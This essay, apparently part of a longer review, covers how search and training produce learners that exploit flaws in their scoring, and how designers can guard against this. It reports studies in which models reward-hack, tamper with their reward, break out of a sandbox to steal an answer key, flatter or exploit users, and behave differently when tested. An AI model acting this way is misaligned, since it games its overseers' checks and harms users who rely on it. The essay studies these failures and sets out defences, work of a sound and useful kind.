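The search may even favour a stand-in objective because it saves the learner work. A child avoids stubbing a toe because it hurts, and doesn't have to calculate how the injury would affect its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

For exploits, the most important distinction is between aiming to do the task and aiming to raise the recorded score. Both aims lead to the same behaviour unless the learner can reach a flaw in the scoring. A test with no reachable flaw therefore won't distinguish them, just as it didn't distinguish the careful learner from the honest one in the ten-arm game.

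### The dispute over counting

Hubinger and colleagues argue that many more objectives fit the training data by coincidence than match the intended one, so they expect most high-scoring mesa-optimisers to have a wrong objective. Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this kind of argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Their main target is a related argument in *Scheming AIs*, that training may well produce schemers because a schemer can have almost any goal.

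Critics of the counting argument reply that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks fail to generalise. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit additions. An astronomical number of functions fit those examples, and almost all of them give wrong answers everywhere else, yet networks trained on this problem do generalise. Other researchers deliberately trained classifiers that were nearly perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data, and found that their weights were close to those of good classifiers. Ordinary training avoids these bad solutions even though they are nearby. The number of wrong solutions is therefore weak evidence of which solution training will find.

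Defenders of the counting argument answered in the comments that a sensible count gives more weight to solutions that training reaches easily. Simple functions correspond to many more settings of the weights, which is why networks learn addition. The weighted count can still favour an aim the designers didn't intend, if that aim is the simplest one that fits the training data. A 2026 post, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, limits the argument to cases where there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. The two sides disagree about whether training provides such a reason.

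An experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, which the commenters also discussed, partly supports both sides. An agent in a video game was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels, the agent learned to go for the coin. It could have learned some bizarre rule that also fitted the new levels, so this result counts against the cruder counting argument. However, the researchers could correct the agent's aim because they knew to vary the coin's position, and designers would not know what to vary for a feature they had not anticipated.

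One defender added that a learner that understood it was in training would give the right answers whatever its aim, so no amount of variety would help, but doubted that this describes today's language models well.

### Predicting behaviour without an inner goal

Belrose and Pope also argue that we would learn little from an inner objective even if we found one. They regard goals as descriptions people give to patterns of behaviour, and they would rather predict behaviour from the training data. Suppose a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate $N$ plans for an operation, uses a classifier to estimate how likely each is to end in a malpractice suit, and picks the one rated safest. They argue that even a huge $N$ would not make this system plot to prevent lawsuits. It would pick plans that the classifier wrongly rates as extremely safe, such as one in which staff clean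 the operating theatre constantly and never operate.

This is a good reply to fears of scheming, but the planner is also a clear case of an exploit. Its inner search has found a flaw in the code that scores its plans, and no patient gets an operation. Belrose and Pope also acknowledge that their approach leaves open which learned patterns take over when a system meets unfamiliar situations.

Researchers can test for one kind of aim without deciding whether the network represents it as a goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The work came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety-testing organisation. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One set described graders that reward a compact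 way of writing loops in code and a developer that prefers the ordinary way. The other set reversed the two. They then measured

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often a copy's code has the feature $f$ rather than its opposite, $G$ is the grader and $D$ the developer, and the subscripts give their preferences. The gap is large and positive if the model sides with the grader, and negative if it sides with the developer.

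They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only at capabilities and had not yet included safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. An open model that other researchers had trained to reward-hack had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. In a test where a model could complete its task only by breaking a promise, the late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

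Most of this evidence concerns coding style, and the method retrains the model it measures. But it detects a difference that ordinary testing would miss, because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one can act identically while they are being graded.

### A mechanism that nobody wrote

Clear examples of learners with goals of their own are scarce. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that systems at the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers. The best-studied candidate since then is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them.

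Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed this network, whose training rewarded good play and did not include any planning method. They found that the network stores its future moves in particular parts of its memory, which they call path channels. It builds a plan by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces a negative signal that travels back along the path and cancels it, so another path can replace it. When they erased the stored contents of the 59 path channels, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, also found signs of an internal search in a Sokoban agent.

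Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimisers that act in an environment exist. Their Sokoban-playing network's internal values also differ from its training reward. Training subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the network's path channels do not represent length. The network usually takes the shorter path only because a shorter path connects to its target sooner. The researchers were able to use this to make it take the longer of two paths. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, and they say that nobody has settled whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal.

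The sceptics' point still stands for learners with harmful goals, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about exploits, which don't require a goal. For example, the networks that alternated between eating and not eating had hardly any connections.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approach the question from the kinds of mistakes that models make. They run a model repeatedly on the same task and split its error into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes from run to run. Their measure of incoherence is

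$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

The effect of model size varies between experiments. The researchers think the results point to future AI systems that sometimes cause accidents through unpredictable behaviour but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That would be reassuring about hidden goals, but exploits are more likely to show up as bias (consistent error), because a search keeps tricks that work repeatedly.

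The Sokoban study also shows how much work it takes to understand a mechanism that nobody wrote. An engineer can read the code of a hand-written planner, but at least four papers over six years have examined this type of network, which is tiny by modern standards, and the latest leaves 21 of the 96 channels unexplained. The work gave the researchers some control over the network as well as a better understanding of it. When they made the path-extending connections 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a 40 × 40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

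### Learning that continues after the test

A learner's behaviour can change after it is tested. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how far AI agents' behaviour departs from their test results as they gain experience. One coding agent, built on a large open model, initially refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After three rounds of repairing software and storing the strategies it had found useful, it refused 54.4%, although its weights had not changed.

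A drop in refusals is not an exploit, since it earned the agent nothing, but a second experiment comes closer to showing one. The team wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave a record of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, several leading models chose the action with the best record over the one that served the person. In one case, a medical agent reassured a patient with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Without the records, no model did anything unsafe.

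The researchers wrote those records to make a shortcut tempting, so the 60% is weak evidence about ordinary use. In a third experiment, a customer-service agent built up its own memory over 100 simulated conversations, and the researchers tested it after every ten. It behaved well until round 60, when its results collapsed. Its logs record an unreasonable refund shortly before the collapse, for which it received a high rating. If the designers had tested it only at round 50, they would have approved it.

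It is less clear whether these agents learned from the ratings. Kwon and colleagues found that reversing the rewards in a model's context hardly affected its later answers, so the agents here may have been copying frequent past actions instead. Reversing the ratings in the stored records would show whether they were. The result is much the same for a designer, because either way the behaviour came from experience the agent gathered after its approval.

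*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulated household. Harmful requests succeeded much more often soon after the agents began to store experience, even though every stored experience came from a harmless task. The rate never returned to its starting level, and in runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining.

Further training can also make a test out of date. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 language models to please simulated users, half of whom were happiest with harmful encouragement or political flattery. Most safety benchmarks run before training did not predict which models would learn to exploit those users. The exception was a sycophancy benchmark, which helped when a model had to infer what the user wanted to hear. Model size was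 not a reliable predictor either, as larger models exploited users less in a therapy setting and more in the other two. With only 11 models, none of them large, these correlations are rough.

### Organisms that played dead

Tests are part of the environment, so a search can select for behaviour that passes them. The biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria encountered this with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. Organisms could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how they became robust to mutations, so he tried to stop them from getting faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

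Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that his test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. They had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying, so they looked dead in the test but copied quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, so that the organisms could not tell the two apart. Copying speeds still rose, because organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. One that did so half the time had an even chance of seeming slow during the test. The system ran the test only after a mutation, so an organism presumably had to seem slow only once, and its unmutated descendants could then keep the benefit. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

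The test deleted the organisms that revealed their speed and left those that didn't, though none of them intended to deceive anyone. Højmark and colleagues were among those who reported in 2026 that language models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

Learners found by search may be no harder to test than hand-written ones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* points out that, for many programs, nobody can work out the result without running them, and this applies to hand-written code too. A hand-written learning algorithm can also find a loophole after its designers have approved it.

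The doubt seems justified for learned update rules, which receive little information and are easy to compare with hand-written ones, but not for agents that take in a rich stream of observations. An engineer can read UCB, a standard rule for choosing between arms, and see that it uses only past rewards, so a faulty display can't affect it. To find out whether the display affects an evolved agent, the engineer has to think of that possibility and design a test for it.

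### Correcting the learner or correcting the search

Designers can correct a learner by retraining it or giving it new instructions. They can correct the search by changing its tasks, its score or its rule for what to keep. If they correct only the learner, the search is likely to produce the same fault in the next one. Changing only the search may leave the current learner with what it has already picked up, as happened when the self-editing agents inherited tampering from early ancestors.

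Another of Shao and colleagues' experiments shows the limits of correcting only the learner. They used AFlow, which searches for better ways of linking model calls, to improve an agent's programming. The agent's refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The workflow it found looked harmless, with the model writing three answers and another step choosing the best. But that step tended to choose detailed answers, which do more damage when the request is harmful. When the researchers added an instruction to consider safety to that step, refusals rose only to 13.1%. The search would still favour the same workflow, because it scored workflows only on programming.

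In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported an Anthropic study in which a model that learned to reward-hack in the company's production training environments also misbehaved elsewhere. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, it misbehaved both in safety evaluations and in realistic tasks where it acted as an agent. Two of the remedies that worked were more varied safety training and "inoculation prompting", in which the training instructions permit the cheating so that the model is less likely to carry the habit into other situations, though neither closes the loophole. Eshuijs and colleagues object that the study used closed models and reported few details of the training, so outsiders can't easily repeat it or tell whether its findings hold for other models.

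In a follow-up from Anthropic, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, it then broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems to steal an answer key. The original model never made such attacks. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward. In evaluations without a clear grader, however, it appeared aligned, and the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or of seeking reward beyond the current episode.

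The learned cheating spread widely, but mostly to situations where cheating could help. This gives some support to critics of the idea of inner goals, since the model's behaviour follows fairly directly from what its training rewarded. It also makes testing harder, and Qi and colleagues say it is very hard to tell from normal behavioural evaluations that this model is misaligned.

After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. In response, it renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour, which changes the search. It also continued to expand alignment training, which changes the learner.

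Corrections to the learner are harder to verify. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may change only a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), another Anthropic study, training on cases like those in a test improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas, however, carried over to its own conduct. A correction also has to survive later training. When Anthropic used AI agents to find remedies for ten alignment failures, it did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

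## What can designers do about it?

Correcting a learner after it has found an exploit is slow, and it is hard to tell whether the correction worked. Designers can also try to avoid rewarding exploits during the search, or look for them before anyone relies on the system.

### Varying what should not matter

The oldest safeguard comes from robotics. Researchers in the 1990s wanted to evolve robot controllers in simulation, because testing hundreds of thousands of candidates on a real robot takes too long, but controllers often relied on details that only the simulation had. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, proposed that even a crude simulation will do if a controller can't score well by relying on its inaccuracies. His method has four steps:

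1. List the few interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the task requires, such as how the robot moves when its motors turn, and model only those.
2. Identify everything else in the simulation that a controller could rely on. Change it at random from one trial to the next, so widely that the only practical strategy is to ignore it.
3. Change the modelled interactions slightly between trials too, by about as much as the model might be wrong.
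4. Score each controller on its average over several trials, which favours controllers that succeed every time.

Designers have to make the changes between trials. In an earlier experiment, Jakobi and his colleagues instead added extra noise throughout every trial, and the controllers evolved to use it. These controllers did well in simulation but failed badly on the real robot, which had less noise.

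In one test of the method, a small wheeled robot had to drive down a corridor, pass a light on its left or right, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. Jakobi never simulated the junction. When the robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program moved it to the middle of a second one, facing the wall. The real maze has an opening behind the robot at that point, so the simulated sensors gave high, low or random readings there, depending on the trial. A network that took about four hours of computing to evolve then solved the real maze in all 60 runs.

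In the other test, a robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square while lamps flashed overhead. Controllers that other researchers had evolved on the real robot were about 80% reliable at best, and failed if someone opened the blinds. Jakobi's controllers succeeded in 195 of 200 real runs, and he was standing in the light during one of the five failures.

According to Jakobi, the hardest step is spotting what to vary. Suppose a real sensor returns some value between 0 and 13, but the programmer makes the simulated one always return 7. Controllers can come to depend on the 7, though the programmer may never have thought of it as a feature. Variation also makes the task harder. In the camera experiment, Jakobi first used the type of network from the earlier work, and repeated runs produced nothing reliable until he changed it.

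Designers of physical devices have to vary the physical conditions. Gordon and Bentley describe an example in *On Evolvable Hardware*, a review of evolved electronics. Thompson took the final population from his tone detector experiment and continued the search on five chips, which he kept at the limits of conditions that included temperature, power supply, nearby electronics and position on the chip. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases.

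Thompson and Layzell later gave the search a 6 MHz clock signal, which circuits could use or ignore. Two students, Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, summarise the scoring in a set of slides. Each circuit ran on four chips at once, and its score was

$$F = \min_{c=1,\ldots,4} E_c$$

where $E_c$ measures how well chip $c$ separated the two tones, minus a penalty for a flickering output. Taking the worst score matters. A circuit that was perfect on three chips and useless on the fourth would earn three-quarters of the maximum under an average, but almost nothing here.

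The resulting circuit worked almost perfectly and withstood changes in temperature. Gordon and Bentley report that an ordinary digital simulation reproduced its behaviour exactly, which no simulation had managed for the original tone detector. The rules did not require a circuit that simple logic could describe. This is good evidence that variation can remove a dependence on physical quirks, though the clock may have helped too, since it gave the search an easier way to keep time.

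Varying a feature between trials is less effective against a learner, which can check whether the feature works in the current trial before using it. Jakobi's argument that a controller can't be reliable if it depends on something unreliable doesn't rule out this strategy. In the ten-arm game, a display that was right in only a few training games still gave an advantage to the learner that tried the displayed arm once. To remove the incentive to try it, designers have to make the display useless in every game.

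Roboticists now call this kind of training "domain randomisation", and they use it to train neural networks in simulators while varying properties such as friction, mass and lighting. In 2019, OpenAI used it to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, and reported signs that the network, which had a memory, was learning about its current surroundings and adapting to them as it ran. That ability helped the hand cope with the real world. The same ability could help a learner find out which bugs its environment has.

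### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

EURISKO's protected core and the sealed-off scorer in the Meta-Agent Challenge were both ways of keeping a system away from the code that judges it. Lu and colleagues also wanted to stop a coding agent from secretly using a stronger model, a leaked access key or a model running on its own machine. They required all calls to language models to go through a proxy in the scoring container. The proxy logged the calls and enforced a quota, and another program scanned the agent's files for forbidden connections.

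However, a scorer has to give the agent some feedback, and any feedback can leak answers. The scorer in this benchmark could report which development questions an agent had got right. If those questions were multiple choice with four options, a coding agent could submit a program that always answers A, then one that always answers B, then one that always answers C. After three submissions it would know every answer without touching the scoring code. Only a separate test set that the agent can't submit to during development makes those answers useless.

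Giving less feedback reduces the leak but also slows honest work. In Harmony Harness, Yu and colleagues used the attack only for scoring and hid it from the agent while the agent wrote code. Their evolving system still received reports of which property had failed, because it needed them to decide what to change.

Isolation is probably the easiest protection against tampering, and it should be routine for any system that can edit files. It doesn't help when the measure is poor, and the harness variant that got a perfect score with insecure code was isolated. Isolation can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. For example, a patch in AIDE²'s final agent affected how the agent's own private scoring ran.

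### Different scores for the learner and the search

AIDE² lets the agent see a public score but selects between agents on a private one, and its rate of reward hacking fell over the run. The private score is hidden from the agent doing the task, but the agent that proposes rewrites reads the grades of all earlier versions, so over many rounds the outer search can overfit to them. Srikanth and colleagues therefore distinguish doing well on the private data for the selection tasks from doing well on benchmarks that never influenced selection, and only the second is a held-out test of the whole search.

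Picking the version with the best grade also rewards luck. If 100 versions of an agent were equally good, and chance made their grades vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best grade would be about 0.025 too high on average. Srikanth and colleagues averaged several runs of each task to reduce the noise, but they warn that a lucky rewrite, once accepted, becomes the starting point for everything after it. Checking whether a difference is due to luck is expensive. When they compared two agents in the role of proposing rewrites, with three runs of 50 steps each, the average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, and they judged that a firm answer would cost too much.

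A theoretical paper proposes a rule for accepting changes. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, require a change to pass two gates:

$$\hat{R}_V(\text{old}) - \hat{R}_V(\text{new}) \ge \tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{capacity} \le K(m)$$

Here $\hat{R}_V$ is the average error on validation data, which the learner did not train on, and $\tau$ is a margin that makes lucky improvements less likely to pass. Capacity measures the range of patterns the learner could fit; a curve with many bends, for example, can fit more patterns than a straight line. The cap $K(m)$ depends on the number of training examples, $m$, and has to cover every form the learner could take after further changes.

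The paper proves that if capacity can grow without limit, changes that each look like an improvement can make a learnable task unlearnable. With both gates in place, each accepted change lowers the true error. But the proofs assume that all the data come from one fixed source. If a bug leaks answers in both the training and validation data, a learner that uses it has a lower true error by this definition and will pass both gates.

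What goes into the score matters as much as who sees it. Yu and colleagues kept separate scores for whether code works and whether it resists attack, and chose the final harness by its weaker score:

$$H^\dagger = \arg\max_H\, \min\big(f_{\text{func}}(H),\, f_{\text{sec}}(H)\big)$$

Suppose one harness scores 90% on function and 50% on security, and another scores 69% on both. Averaging would favour the first harness, while this rule picks the second. The rule can still mislead, because a harness may produce working code on some tasks and secure code on others. If 60% of solutions work and 60% are secure, anywhere from 20% to 60% could be both. Yu and colleagues therefore also report the share of solutions that are both working and secure. When they optimised for working code alone, security improved only slightly.

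A good test can also go out of date. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly optimise small programs that check whether a user has permission to do something. Such a program can do less work by storing each decision and checking again only when the user's access token changes. This shortcut passed every test. The researchers then changed the rules so that someone could withdraw permission further up the chain without changing the token. Under the new rules, 22 of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised allowed unauthorised actions, while the unoptimised original still worked correctly.

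New tests revealed the fault but didn't always remove it. In a second experiment with 48 runs, the search used components from existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, and ranked programs by their stored scores. In 22 runs it kept choosing an unsafe program, although its archive always contained a correct one. After the researchers rescored the archive under the new rules, none of the programs still in use were unsafe according to the original tests, but a separate set of tests found unsafe behaviour in 3 of the 48 runs.

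Zhang and colleagues also found that some systems keep the current program running when every proposed replacement fails, even if the current program has failed too. They recommend going back to an earlier version that passes the current tests, or pausing if there isn't one. In their main study, systems that did this ended with fully correct programs that cost over 43% less to run, not counting the extra testing. These results come from small, artificial tasks, but the remedy is simple enough that most self-improving systems could adopt it.

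### Removing actions and connections

Taking an option away, as the tokamak team did with the coils, works only if designers know which option to remove.

Gordon and Bentley describe a Japanese group that wanted to evolve circuits in simulation and then run them on a real chip, so it banned feedback, meaning any path from a component's output back to its own input. The behaviour of a loop can depend on tiny delays, which differ between the simulator and the chip. Without loops, a circuit eventually settles on the same answer in both.

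The ban was possible because the group knew that timing was the problem. By contrast, John Koza and his colleagues evolved many analogue circuits in a simulator but could not build them, partly because the simulator allowed extremely high currents. A limit on current would have ruled out those designs, but the researchers would have had to think of adding it.

Designers can also cut the link between what a learner does now and what it gains later, as context swapping does by moving learners between copies of an environment. For systems that can reach people, the most important connections are usually internet access, email accounts and money. Withholding these is the main way to keep strangers out of the environment that designers actually build, and it works even when nobody can predict what the system would do to those people. However, it also prevents the system from doing jobs that require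 such access, such as answering email.

### Searching for exploits first

Since searches are good at finding exploits, designers can run one to look for them before the real training. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the games company Electronic Arts, compares learning agents with the scripted characters that studios normally use for automatic testing. Scripted characters follow a prepared map of walkable routes, so they rarely go where nobody expects a player to go.

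The researchers planted a bug by letting players pass through one wall of a small test level. The learning agent, which earned reward for getting closer to its goals, soon found the shortcut, but the scripted agent never did. In a second level, the researchers hid five spots where a player would get stuck, and all five could be identified from where learning agents ran out of time. The system could carry out about as many actions per second as 3,000 human players.

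Early in training the agents spread over the whole map, but by the end they kept to a nearly perfect route, so a tester who looked only at the finished agent would miss most of the map. Bergdahl and colleagues recommend using learning agents in addition to scripted tests. They knew in advance which bugs were there, so the experiment is weak evidence that learning agents can find unfamiliar kinds of bugs.

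A search for exploits has to be about as thorough as the training that follows, since a flaw such as box-surfing may show up only late in training. Someone also has to look at the high-scoring behaviour and recognise any exploits, because the reward alone doesn't identify them.

One idea in Gordon and Bentley's review could make exploits easier to recognise. Adrian Stoica and his colleagues scored some of their evolved circuits in simulation and others on real hardware, to favour designs that worked in both. They also suggested rewarding circuits that behave differently in the two, to find new behaviour that simulators don't capture. The same reward would steer a search towards a simulator's mistakes, and the size of the difference would show when it had found one. This requires a trustworthy second environment, which games don't usually have.

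Language models can audit benchmarks in a similar way, though Lu and colleagues found that getting them to try can be difficult. Even a cooperative model could miss mistakes, because when it reads code it will probably find mostly those that resemble ones it has seen before.

### Inspecting the result and proving things about it

Designers can also examine what the search produced, which works best when they have a specific question. Thompson and Layzell couldn't fully explain the tone detector, but they found that its loops settled on every pulse, which makes a slow drift into some other behaviour less likely. The Sokoban studies similarly found where a network stores its plans but left some of its channels unexplained. Checking whether a learner's choices depend on one known feature, such as a display, should be much easier than fully explaining the learner.

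Readable code doesn't solve the problem either. The final AIDE² agent is an ordinary program, but Srikanth and colleagues call their discovered agents complex and hard to interpret. They can't say which parts improve the results and which are left over from earlier steps.

A mathematical proof can cover every case, including those that nobody thought to test. The main obstacle has been the effort required. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI systems may reduce that effort, since one has already turned a proof about an AlphaEvolve construction into a form that a computer could verify.

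Proofs about code could rule out some of the exploits described earlier. FunSearch's programs changed the stored answer in the computer's memory. A proof that candidate programs can write only to their own memory would have ruled this out. But each proof covers only one property, under the conditions it assumes. For example, a proof that a scoring program never crashes doesn't show that it measures the right thing.

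Proofs about software also rely on the hardware behaving as its makers describe. Gordon and Bentley explain that logic gates are amplifiers, which manufacturers guarantee will act like perfect switches only within certain limits on timing and operating conditions. Thompson's first circuit ignored those timing rules. A proof that treated its cells as perfect switches would have described a different circuit from the one on the chip, and would not have accounted for the effects of radio waves or a nearby soldering iron.

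### What the safeguards cost

Most of these safeguards also prevent some useful discoveries. Krenn's program found a new way to entangle photons because he hadn't ruled it out, and Layzell's radios failed as oscillators but were a new kind of sensor. Gordon and Bentley argue that evolution doesn't need the simplifying rules human designers rely on, and that these rules often do nothing but keep it from finding novel designs. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) describe the general problem as a tension between control and creativity, because people value such searches for producing results nobody specified.

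Some safeguards rule out more useful designs than others. Banning feedback removes a whole class of circuits, good and bad. Varying the conditions removes only designs that don't work across them, so unusual designs can survive. The circuit that Thompson and Layzell evolved on four chips was robust, yet it was full of brief, irregular signals, and Thompson suggested that such circuits may lie outside what human digital designers would consider. Isolating the evaluator rules out the fewest useful designs, because few useful discoveries involve editing one's own score.

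Designers can also postpone some restrictions on the search. Thompson first let it use anything the chip could do, then continued it under varied conditions. This order makes sense in a simulator or laboratory, where an exploit does no damage, but it is a poor choice for a tokamak or a system that can contact strangers.

The table shows which kinds of unanticipated feature each safeguard can deal with. "People" covers human judges as well as users and strangers whom a system might influence.

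| Safeguard | Bug in the environment | Physical effect | Flaw in the evaluator | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying conditions | Yes, if the bug stops paying in every version | Yes, on several devices under varied conditions | Only if the evaluator varies too | A little, by changing judges |
| Isolating the evaluator | No | No | Stops tampering, but not a poor measure | Only by restricting contact with judges |
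| Separate scores and held-out tests | Only if the bug is missing from the held-out test | Only if the test uses other hardware or surroundings | Yes, if the two scores don't share the flaw | Only if the judges differ |
| Removing actions or connections | Yes, for known routes | Yes, for known routes | Yes, for known routes | Yes, the main protection, but it limits what the system can do |
| Searching for exploits first | Yes, where simulation is cheap | Slow, because it needs real devices | Yes, if someone checks the high scores | Hard to rehearse safely |
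| Inspection and proof | Yes, for stated properties of code | Inspection sometimes; proof only within its model of the hardware | Shows that the code meets its specification, not that the specification is right | Proof, no; inspection may show that a system relies on them |
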